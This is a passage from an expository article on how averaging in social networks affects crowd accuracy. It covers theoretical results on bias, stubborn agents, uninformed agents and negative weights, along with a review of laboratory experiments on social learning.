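If every signal is 20 pounds too high on average, so is the consensus, whatever the weights. If instead each agent i's signal has its own bias b_i, the consensus of a given conversation is off by Σ π_i b_i on average, which is zero only if the biases cancel when weighted by influence.

Suppose half of a group of 100 guess 40 pounds too high on average and the other half 40 pounds too low. In symmetric pairwise averaging, everyone has the same influence, so the biases cancel exactly. If one person at a time moves halfway towards another's belief, the biases cancel only approximately. With Galton's spread of guesses, the remaining bias raises the typical error from 8.7 pounds to 9.6, but the error still shrinks to zero as the group grows. Mudekereza's version of the theorem doesn't cover this second case, because it requires the biases to cancel in every conversation.

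The error persists if bias is correlated with influence. In the society of two equally large communities, one community had 62.5 percent of the influence. If its members guess 40 pounds too high and the other community's members guess 40 pounds too low, the consensus is 10 pounds too high on average, however many people there are.

Agents might learn whom to trust if they eventually found out the truth. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (Eger, 2018) studies agents who discuss a long series of topics and learn the correct answer after each one. They then add a fixed amount to the weight they give everyone who came within a set distance of that answer. If all signals are unbiased, a large group eventually reaches correct answers. If some agents are biased, the consensus is generally a mixture of biased and unbiased signals, and can be very far from the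 truth if enough agents are biased.

This rule fails because biased people are sometimes close to the truth too. Suppose that half the group makes unbiased guesses with a standard deviation of 62 pounds, while the other half guesses 40 pounds too high on average with a standard deviation of 20. If the errors are normally distributed and agents reward signals within 20 pounds of the truth, they reward unbiased people 25 percent of the time and biased people 16 percent. The biased half therefore keeps about 38 percent of the weight, which makes a large group's consensus about 15 pounds too high.

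Ignoring biased people isn't always right either. Eger points out that one biased layperson may be a better guide than one expert if the expert's guesses vary widely. In this example, the layperson's typical error is 45 pounds and the expert's is 62. With a hundred of each, the experts' average is typically off by about 6 pounds, while the laypeople's is still off by about 40.

### Weights that depend on signals

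People may listen more to some estimates than to others because of what those estimates are. If the signals are unbiased, the average consensus is

μ + Σ_i cov(π_i, p_i(0)).

The consensus is therefore biased upward if people gain influence by guessing high. Suppose each signal is equally likely to be 60 pounds too high or too low, and everyone gives high guessers three times as much weight as low guessers. In a large group, high guessers have about three quarters of the influence, so the consensus is about 30 pounds too high. The group isn't wise, even though nobody has more than a tiny share of the influence and E[M] goes to zero.

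People can benefit from listening more to those who are accurate, as feedback allows them to do in some laboratory networks. Suppose each signal is 20 or 100 pounds too high or too low, with all four errors equally likely. In a group of 100, the plain average has a typical error of 7.2 pounds. If everyone gives the more accurate half five times as much weight, the typical error falls to about 3.3 pounds.

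The improvement depends on the errors being symmetric. Suppose two thirds of people guess 30 pounds too high and one third guess 60 pounds too low, so the signals are unbiased overall. The more accurate people are then the ones who guessed too high, and doubling their weight makes the consensus in a large group 12 pounds too high, whereas the plain average would be correct.

### Agents who don't listen

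Como and colleagues, following Acemoglu and others (2013), call agents stubborn if they never change their beliefs. With fixed weights, a random walk that traces a belief back to its source stops when it reaches a stubborn agent. If influence could otherwise travel from any agent to any other, only the stubborn agents' signals count in the long run. When there are several, the weight of one stubborn agent's signal in an agent's final belief is the probability that a walk from the agent reaches that stubborn agent first. These probabilities usually differ between agents, so the group stays divided. With k stubborn agents, no final belief can have a variance below σ²/k, so a growing group can become wise only if its number of stubborn agents keeps growing.

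With random weights, beliefs may never settle. Suppose Ann always believes 1,140 pounds and Ben 1,260, and in each round Carol moves halfway towards one of their beliefs, chosen by a coin toss. If we write her position between them as a binary fraction, with 0 at Ann's belief and 1 at Ben's, each toss inserts a new digit right after the point. Her belief keeps changing, and in the long run it is equally likely to be anywhere between 1,140 and 1,260.

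A stubborn agent's belief may not be an honest signal. *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of *Granular DeGroot Dynamics*, shows that one "bot" with a fixed opinion eventually brings any finite connected network to that opinion.

Small misperceptions can be just as harmful. Suppose that 787 people have equal influence and one of them mishears their neighbours, ending up a pound too high every round. The group's average then rises by 1/787 of a pound per round, without limit. Random errors also accumulate, but more slowly. Popescu and Vaidya (2026) study agents whose beliefs receive fresh noise every round in *Rank-One Fluctuations in Averaging-Learning Dynamics*. The agents stay relatively close together, but their common value drifts in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. If each of the 787 beliefs receives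 an independent error of about a pound per round, the typical drift is 1 pound after 787 rounds and 36 pounds after a million.

Amir and colleagues' remedy is for agents to ignore small differences. Agents keep their belief if it is within ε of their neighbours' average, and otherwise move only until it is. (For technical reasons, they start from the belief they held two rounds earlier.)

For example, suppose that people stand in a long line and all know the truth, except for a bot whose belief is 600 pounds too high. With ε = 1 pound, the belief of someone k places from the bot is never more than (25 − k)² pounds too high, for k up to 25. Each of these limits is exactly 1 pound below the average of the limits on either side, so an agent whose belief reaches its limit moves no higher. Nobody 25 or more places from the bot is affected. Under ordinary averaging, everyone in the line would end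 up 600 pounds too high.

Amir and colleagues prove that, for any margin of error and any positive chance of failure, a small enough ε brings all but a bounded number of agents within that margin of the truth. This holds even if there are a bounded number of bots and everyone else misperceives their neighbours' beliefs by up to 0.9ε. But the agents don't get arbitrarily close to the truth as the group grows. The proof requires a limit on how many neighbours anyone has. It also requires that the number of people within a given number of steps not grow too quickly with distance, which allows a grid but rules out a network that keeps branching like a tree. Finally, the proof assumes fixed, equal weights, so it doesn't show that the remedy works when weights are random.

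### Agents who start without an opinion

Many people have no opinion about a subject until someone mentions it. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2016) models this by giving signals to only k members of a network. Everyone else starts with no belief, adopts the average of the first beliefs they hear, and averages as usual from then on.

How much a signal counts now depends on how many people hear it before any other. If 100 people stand in a row and only the first two have signals, the second person's signal reaches everyone further down the row before the first person's and ends up with about 99 percent of the influence. If all 100 people had signals, nobody would have much more than 1 percent. More generally, Banerjee and colleagues find that a signal's influence is roughly the share of all ties that belong to people closer to its source than to any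 other signal's source.

With k initial signals, each of variance σ², the variance of the consensus is between σ²/k and σ². So the group can become wise only if k grows without bound and no single signal keeps a fixed share of the influence. A network where everyone has few ties no longer guarantees the second condition.

Banerjee and colleagues prove this with a branching tree inside a large circle. The tips of the tree link to the circle at equal intervals, and nobody has more than three neighbours. If the tree has 15 levels of branches, the circle has about 43 million people and the links are about 438 places apart. Almost everyone is on the circle, so a few randomly placed signals will almost certainly start there. The first signal to reach a link crosses the tree in at most 32 rounds and comes out at all the other links, usually before any other signal has reached one. As the network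 grows, one signal's expected influence approaches 100 percent.

Real networks seem much less extreme. In simulations, the networks of 75 villages lost an average of 21.6 percent of the information. A quarter of the villages lost about a third or more, and another quarter lost about 13 percent or less. Differences in how evenly the initial signals divided the network explained about a fifth of this variation. Banerjee and colleagues prove that grid-like networks with a few shortcuts preserve nearly all the information.

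### Negative weights

Razaq and Altafini let agents give negative weight to people they oppose. If each agent's weights still sum to one and the group agrees, the influence weights also sum to one, so the consensus remains unbiased. But some influence weights may be negative, and the consensus can then lie outside the range of the original signals.

The consensus may be more accurate than the plain average. In one example, three people have influence weights of −0.12, 0.78 and 0.34, and their signals have variances of 6, 1 and 1. The consensus has a variance of 0.80, compared with 0.89 for the plain average, mainly because the least accurate person has little influence.

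When some weights are negative, however, checking that the largest influence weight goes to zero isn't enough to establish accuracy, and E[H] itself must go to zero. With independent signals the variance still depends on H, but H can now exceed the largest weight. Suppose that half of the agents have influence 1/n + 1/√n and the other half 1/n − 1/√n. The weights sum to one and each goes to zero as the group grows, but H is 1 + 1/n, so the consensus is slightly less accurate than a single signal.

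If opposition splits the group into two camps, the consensus can also become biased. In one of Razaq and Altafini's examples, the truth is 5, but on average one person ends at −1.96 and the other two at 1.96. The group's average becomes more predictable but less accurate, as its variance falls from 1.44 to 0.10 and its mean moves from 5 to 0.65. The two camps settle on opposite numbers, which make more sense as positions for and against a policy than as estimates of an ox's weight. Eger similarly finds that people who distance themselves from others they dislike can end up arbitrarily far from the truth, even if everyone's signal is almost perfect.

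### Making the best use of the signals

A group can be wise even if it wastes about half of its information, as happens when one person at a time moves halfway to another's belief.

For independent, unbiased signals, the influence weights that minimize the variance of the group's estimate are proportional to 1/σ_i², where σ_i² is the variance of person i's signal. The minimum variance is 1/Σ(1/σ_i²). *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks* (Tian, Wang and Bullo, 2022) compares a group's estimate after discussion with the plain average of its signals. Discussion can't improve on the plain average if all signals are equally accurate. If accuracy varies, discussion helps when more accurate people have more influence, but not too much more.

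For example, suppose Ben's signal has twice the variance of Ann's. Ann's best share of the influence is two thirds, and any share between one half and five sixths is better than the plain average. Tian and colleagues prove that discussion always helps if more accurate people have more influence and the ratio of any two people's influence doesn't exceed the ratio of their precisions. In this example, their condition covers shares only up to two thirds, but shares between two thirds and five sixths also help, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

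A single expert with all the influence beats a crowd of n people only if the expert's variance is less than 1/n of the crowd's average variance, which is hard to achieve when the crowd is large. In a crowd of 787 with Galton's spread of guesses, the expert's typical error would have to be below 2.2 pounds.

Random weights make the best result harder to reach. If the weights don't depend on the signals, the variance of the consensus is

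Σ_i (E[π_i])²σ_i² + Σ_i var(π_i)σ_i².

Even if average influence is proportional to precision, any variation in influence from one conversation to the next makes the group less accurate than it could be.

With fixed weights, agents can reach the best result by adjusting their self-confidence, z_i. Their influence is proportional to s_i/(1 − z_i), so if every agent chooses

1 − z_i = αs_iσ_i²

with the same small enough α, the centralities cancel and influence is proportional to 1/σ_i². Como and colleagues illustrate this with four agents, for whom α = 12.92 gives the following values.

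| Agent | Standard deviation of signal | Centrality without self-confidence | Self-confidence | Final influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.32 |

Agent 3 is the most central and the least accurate, so it needs the least self-confidence. Agent 2 needs the most, despite being less accurate than agents 1 and 4, because the others give agent 2 so little weight. In this group, the best choices of self-confidence reduce the typical error only slightly, from 0.173 without self-confidence to 0.165. The plain average has a typical error of 0.168.

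Two completely stubborn agents can remain stubborn even though both would benefit if they listened to each other. Suppose that Ann and Ben never listen, and that they are equally accurate and at least as accurate as everyone else. If Ann alone started to listen, everything she heard would eventually trace back to Ben, so she would exchange her signal for one that is no better. The same is true for Ben, so neither gains by changing alone.

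Como and colleagues show that agents escape this trap if they revise their self-confidence one at a time, in random order, and choose randomly among equally good options. Eventually one of them starts listening, and the group then converges to the best possible weights with probability one. However, to calculate the best self-confidence, an agent must know everyone's accuracy, centrality and current self-confidence. Agents who knew this could have weighted each other's signals correctly from the start, if they could hear them all.

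## Experiments on averaging, influence and changing networks

The theory assumes that people follow the averaging rule. Experimenters test this assumption by giving people private signals and showing them their neighbours' latest estimates over several rounds. In a few of these experiments people estimate a number, as the theory assumes, but in most they choose between two possible answers. Nearly all the experiments keep the network fixed throughout.

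### Estimating a number

In *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015) asked groups of four to estimate an unknown number. Each person received one signal, drawn from a normal distribution centred on that number. In each of sixteen rounds, they sent an estimate to the people who listened to them. Everyone could see a diagram of the network. The experimenters paid four euros minus half a cent times the squared error in a randomly chosen round, so an error of ten cost 50 cents. Each group played four times, with a new number and new signals each time.

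In one network, the four people sat in a circle and exchanged estimates with their two neighbours. Averaging with equal weights then gives each signal a quarter of the influence. So does perfect reasoning, which means that this network can't tell the two apart. The other network was lopsided:

| Person | Listens to | Heard by | Influence with equal weights | Influence if people favour good listeners |
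|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 38% | 18% |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 3 | 7% | 14% |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 19% | 36% |
| 4 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 36% | 32% |

Persons 3 and 4 have two listeners each. With equal weights, person 4 still has almost twice as much influence as person 3, because person 1 listens to person 4 and everyone listens to person 1. Perfect reasoners would have given each signal a weight of 25 percent.

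In the circle, estimates moved towards equal influence. In the lopsided network, they moved towards the unequal weights that averaging predicts, and came close to them as the groups gained experience. This supports the equation s = sT, at least for four people with fixed weights.

The accuracy of the groups' estimates would have been a much weaker test. With influences of 38, 7, 19 and 36 percent, H is 0.31, so the group is equivalent to one with 3.2 equally influential members instead of four. Its typical error is only 12 percent larger than that of a group that reasons perfectly.

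*Influential listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012) also studied groups of four, but found that people gain influence by listening to many others as well as by having many listeners. In an earlier working paper, Corazzini and colleagues had made the stronger claim that the most influential people were those who listened to the most others, rather than those with the most listeners.

Their explanation is that people put more trust in neighbours who have more sources. People weight each neighbour j, and themselves, in proportion to d_j^ρ, where d_j is the number of others that person j listens to. With ρ = 0 the weights are equal. The last column of the table shows what would happen in the lopsided network with ρ = 1. Person 3, who listens to everyone, would become the most influential, and person 1 would lose half their influence. The group would also be slightly more accurate,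 with 3.5 equal voices.

Brandts and colleagues ran new sessions with the lopsided network that Corazzini and colleagues had used, and the results again fitted equal weights. They also tested the parameters that Corazzini and colleagues had estimated on their own lopsided network, and equal weights predicted behaviour better than those parameters did.

Battiston and Stanca (2015), in *Boundedly Rational Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, point out that the original experiment couldn't separate the effect of listening to more people from the effect of being listened to by more people, because the participants it compared differed in both. In their own network, participants differed only in how many others they listened to. They found that listening to more people increased a person's influence, although participants took only limited account of the network's structure.

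These experimenters agree that people average but disagree about the entries in the weight matrix. The criterion for accuracy allows any weights, so it is compatible with either answer. But the answer matters to a researcher who wants to predict influence from a map of who talks to whom, because in the lopsided network, changing ρ from 0 to 1 changes who has the most influence.

### Choosing between two answers

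In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) ran the same experiment with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 350 students at a selective university in Mexico City. They showed participants two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue ones, the other with the colours reversed, and chose one at random. Each member of a seven-person network received a signal that was right with probability 5/7. In every round, participants guessed which bag had been chosen, after seeing all their neighbours' earlier guesses. A game lasted six rounds on average.

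With only two possible guesses, averaging becomes majority-following, in which people adopt the more common guess among their neighbours and themselves. Majority-followers and Bayesians often guess alike, so Chandrasekhar and colleagues chose three networks in which their guesses would often differ. They can differ in a clan, a group whose members each have at least as many ties inside it as outside. Suppose three friends all know each other, and each also has two outside contacts. If all three guess wrong, each counts three wrong guesses, including their own, and at most two right ones, so majority-followers never change their minds. Bayesians may change theirs, because they consider how their friends came to agree.

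The other cases depend on who can see what. If Ben can see everyone Ann can see and more, a Bayesian Ann should copy Ben's previous guess from the third round on, provided everyone knows the others are Bayesian. Ben should ignore Ann's guesses after the first, since he can learn nothing new from them. Someone who has worked out which colour most of the signals favoured should never change their guess again.

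| What people did when the two theories disagreed | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed with their clan's wrong guess | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Failed to copy a better-informed neighbour | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Changed their guess although they could have known which colour most signals favoured | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| Reacted to a neighbour who had nothing new to tell | 93.1% | 61.4% |

People who reasoned perfectly, and knew that the others did too, would score zero on every line. Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated the mixture of Bayesians and majority-followers that best explained each sample. The Bayesian share was 10 percent among villagers, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 50 percent among students. The student estimate has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so it is consistent with shares from about 14 to 86 percent.

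*A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) later showed that copying a better-informed neighbour is optimal less often than the original paper stated. A person should do so only if that neighbour is also better informed than all their other neighbours. The correction does not change the experimental results.

The villagers' behaviour fits a naive rule, but following the majority has very different consequences from averaging numbers. If the three friends exchanged exact beliefs, their outside contacts would shift them a little in each round, but these small shifts disappear when they exchange only a colour. Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove that exact averaging leads people to the right answer in large networks where nobody has more than a fixed number of ties. Majority-following, however, leaves a fixed share of people wrong forever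 if enough of them belong to small clans. In their simulations on the networks of 75 Indian villages, with signals that were right 60 percent of the time, roughly 20 to 25 percent of people on average got stuck on the wrong answer.

*Local Signals, Global Stakes* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2025) found similar pockets of error in a laboratory experiment. Groups agreed on the correct action less often when networks were larger and had fewer local connections, and when signals were unevenly distributed. In these conditions, small groups of neighbours held on to incorrect beliefs.

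Grimm and Mengel (2020), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, tested seven-person networks shaped like stars, circles and kites. In every game, exactly four of the seven signals were correct. A model in which people follow the majority matched more individual decisions than the Bayesian model did, but each model correctly predicted only about 25 to 30 percent of the beliefs groups agreed on. A model can predict most individual guesses and still get the group's final belief wrong, because one unexpected guess changes what the neighbours see in the next round.

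Grimm and Mengel also varied how much participants knew about the network. Some saw only their own neighbours, some also learned how many neighbours people had in general, and some saw the whole network. This knowledge affected how often people guessed correctly, although it should make no difference to someone who follows the majority. Participants gave less weight to neighbours whose information overlapped, but they adjusted more crudely than a Bayesian would. Like the finding on good listeners, this is stronger evidence against equal weights than against averaging itself.

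In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026) ran 410 games on seven kinds of network. Each network had 18 members, making it much larger than those in most earlier experiments. Signals were right 70 percent of the time, and a game normally ended once nobody had changed their guess for three rounds.

Their clearest test concerns members of tightly knit groups who have no ties outside the group. A majority-follower in that position should adopt the group's majority guess in the second round and keep it. People did so in 80.8 percent of 2,312 cases, but the rate was 96.0 percent among those who already held the majority guess and only 50.1 percent among those who had to switch. Much of the rule's apparent success therefore comes from people who did not have to change their guess.

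Agranov and colleagues tested whether people give their own view more weight than their neighbours' views. They also tested models with random errors, weights that change over time, and a mixture of Bayesians and majority-followers. None of these models fitted the data. In their regressions, being in the minority lowered the chance of a correct second-round guess by about 40 percentage points, and the effect was stronger when the minority was larger. How much people revise their views thus depends on how much the evidence opposes them, whereas the weights in the averaging model don't depend on what the neighbours believe.

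Even so, the averaging rule may be the better of two imperfect descriptions in large groups. Agranov and colleagues report that Choi and others (2023) found the naive model fitted much better than the Bayesian one in an experiment on networks of 40 people. In *An Experiment on Network Density* (2019), Dasaratha and He had people guess one after another, each seeing some of the earlier guesses. Seeing others' guesses improved accuracy twice as much in sparse networks as in dense ones. People who ignore repeated information would produce this pattern, because guesses in a dense network share more sources. However, each person guessed only once, so the experiment tests whether people ignore repetition but does not test repeated averaging.

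### Does discussion make the crowd's average worse?

Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing (2011) asked people to answer factual questions several times while seeing others' earlier answers, a situation that Eger considers consistent with the averaging model. The answers became more alike, but the group's collective error didn't shrink. The experiment became a standard argument for keeping a crowd's members from influencing each other. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), however, found that discussion made the average more accurate in decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts. In centralised networks, where one person had far more contacts than the rest, the average was more likely to get worse.

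Shrinking diversity alone doesn't show that discussion did harm. If p̄ is the average of the current beliefs, then

(1/n) Σ (p_i − μ)² = (p̄ − μ)² + (1/n) Σ (p_i − p̄)².

The left side is the average squared error of individuals, and the right side is the squared error of the group's average plus the diversity of beliefs. If diversity falls and the group's average doesn't change, individuals become more accurate. The average of Galton's 787 guesses was almost exactly right. If the competitors had talked until they all held that average, diversity would have fallen to zero, and the typical individual error would have fallen from 62 pounds to nearly nothing.

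The loss of diversity can still mislead an outsider who uses the spread of answers to measure uncertainty. After discussion, the answers may be within a pound of each other but 50 pounds from the truth.

In the averaging model, discussion can't change the average belief if everyone receives as much weight as they give, so the improvement in decentralised networks must have another cause. Becker and colleagues traced it to a correlation between accuracy and self-weight. People whose first estimates were closer to the truth revised them less. Almaatouq and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, likewise found that accurate people resist social influence more, so their initial beliefs count for more in the group's estimate.

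The formula for self-confidence shows how large this effect can be. In a network that would otherwise give everyone equal influence, a person who keeps a share z of their own belief has influence proportional to 1/(1 − z). Suppose everyone in a group of 100 has an unbiased signal, with a typical error of 20 pounds for half of them and 100 pounds for the other half.

| Who holds on to their own belief | Self-weight of accurate half | Self-weight of inaccurate half | Typical error of consensus, pounds |
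|---|---|---|---|
| The accurate half | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Both halves equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.2 |
| The inaccurate half | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10.1 |

Every line has the same network and the same process of mutual influence. Whether discussion helps depends on whether the confident people are also the accurate ones, which may vary by topic. This could reconcile experiments that seem to contradict each other, although it doesn't prove that the 2011 participants lacked this correlation between confidence and accuracy.

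Centola (2022), in *The network science of collective intelligence*, reviews this dispute and concludes that communication improves a crowd's judgment most reliably when the network is less centralised. Centola co-wrote the 2017 study, but the conclusion also fits the theorem for fixed networks, which says that a crowd fails to reach the truth when someone keeps too much influence.

### A central person who doesn't listen

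Agranov and colleagues studied centralisation more closely. In three of their networks, one person had ties to all 17 others. That person could see everyone's first guess, so they knew almost exactly how many people had received each signal. If everyone had been Bayesian, the central person would have announced the majority colour in the second round and everyone else would have copied it in the third.

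Participants often failed to make the optimal choice at both steps. Central participants whose first guess was in the minority switched to the majority only 48 to 61 percent of the time, depending on the network. In the networks where copying a better-informed neighbour was optimal, the other participants did so only 21 to 60 percent of the time when they disagreed with that neighbour.

These centralised groups did about as well as fully connected ones when the signals were nearly balanced. But they did not improve when more people received correct signals, so they often went wrong even when a large majority had started out right. Fully connected groups did improve with better signals, although they also rarely brought everyone to the correct answer. Networks built around one or two tightly knit groups matched the fully connected network when most signals were right, but often failed when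 the signals were nearly balanced.

The averaging model offers a partial explanation. If everyone underreacts to the same degree, nobody's relative influence changes, and the group only takes longer to agree. Underreaction by a central person does more harm, because that person's influence is already large. In the laboratory, the central person was no less reluctant to switch when a larger majority disagreed with them.

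Agranov and colleagues then changed one detail in a network where nine people all had ties to each other and one of them was also the only contact of the remaining nine. This central person no longer received a private signal, and everyone knew it. The change eliminated over 70 percent of the errors that central people had made in the original games when they started in the minority. Other participants also became more willing to copy the central person, apparently because they no longer suspected that person of sticking to a private opinion.

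The same change makes a large difference in Golub and Jackson's star, where the leader's signal has 83 percent of the influence and the typical error is about 52 pounds. If the leader of 786 followers starts without an opinion and adopts the average of the first beliefs they hear, as in Banerjee and colleagues' model, the consensus is the plain average of the followers' 786 signals. The typical error falls to 2.2 pounds, although the leader is as central as before, because the leader no longer has a signal of their own to spread.

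### Networks that people change themselves

Almaatouq and colleagues compared groups in fixed networks with groups whose members could choose whom to follow. They also varied whether people received feedback on performance. When people could both change their ties and see how well others had done, the network adapted to biased and changing information, and the groups' collective estimates became more accurate than those of their best members.

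Beating the best member is less remarkable when errors are independent, because even a plain average of 12 equally reliable guesses has less than a third of one person's typical error. It is more remarkable when information is biased, because a plain average can't remove a shared error. Almaatouq and colleagues attribute the improvement to accurate people gaining followers and holding on more firmly to their own first estimates.

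Mudekereza argues that even very small amounts of random change are often enough to promote consensus and improve collective intelligence, and describes this as consistent with the findings of Almaatouq and colleagues. The two are compatible, but the experiment doesn't test the theory. Mudekereza's theorem assumes that the weights are independent of the signals, while the participants chose whom to follow based on past accuracy, so their networks didn't change at random.

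Feedback can give reliable people more influence, whereas chance variation around a given average influence only makes the consensus less accurate. The gain in the experiment is therefore evidence for feedback and selection.

An experimenter could test the effect of chance by adding groups whose ties change at random, but as often as in the self-chosen networks. If these groups did no better than groups in fixed networks, the benefit of self-chosen networks would have to come from people choosing their ties well. If they did better, random change might have spread influence more evenly, for example by moving people in and out of a central position.

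### Measuring the largest influence weight

None of these experiments redrew people's weights independently of their signals, so none measured the largest influence weight under the conditions of Mudekereza's theorem. Brandts and colleagues came closest by estimating influence weights, but they used fixed networks.

Their method would not be enough for random weights, because comparing signals with final estimates over many conversations measures only each person's average influence, E[π_i]. Suppose a leader chosen at random for each conversation gets weight 0.9 in a group of four. The leader has 92.5 percent of the influence in that conversation, but each person's average influence is 25 percent, the same as in the circle of four.

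The errors of the consensus reveal the difference, because with independent, unbiased and equally reliable signals their variance is E[H] times that of one signal. An experimenter knows both the right answer and the variance of the signals, and can therefore estimate E[H] from repeated conversations without recording who listened to whom. The inequalities between H and M then give

E[H] ≤ E[M] ≤ √E[H].

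| Group of four | Average influence of each person | E[H] | Range for E[M] | True E[M] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle with equal weights | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Random leader | 25% | 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.925 |

Real participants also make mistakes unrelated to influence. These would add to the variance and inflate the estimate of E[H], so the experimenter would need to compare the results with those of groups whose network stays fixed. Because the theorem concerns growing groups, the experimenter would also need to repeat the measurement at several group sizes. If the estimate of E[H] falls towards zero as the groups grow, so does E[M].
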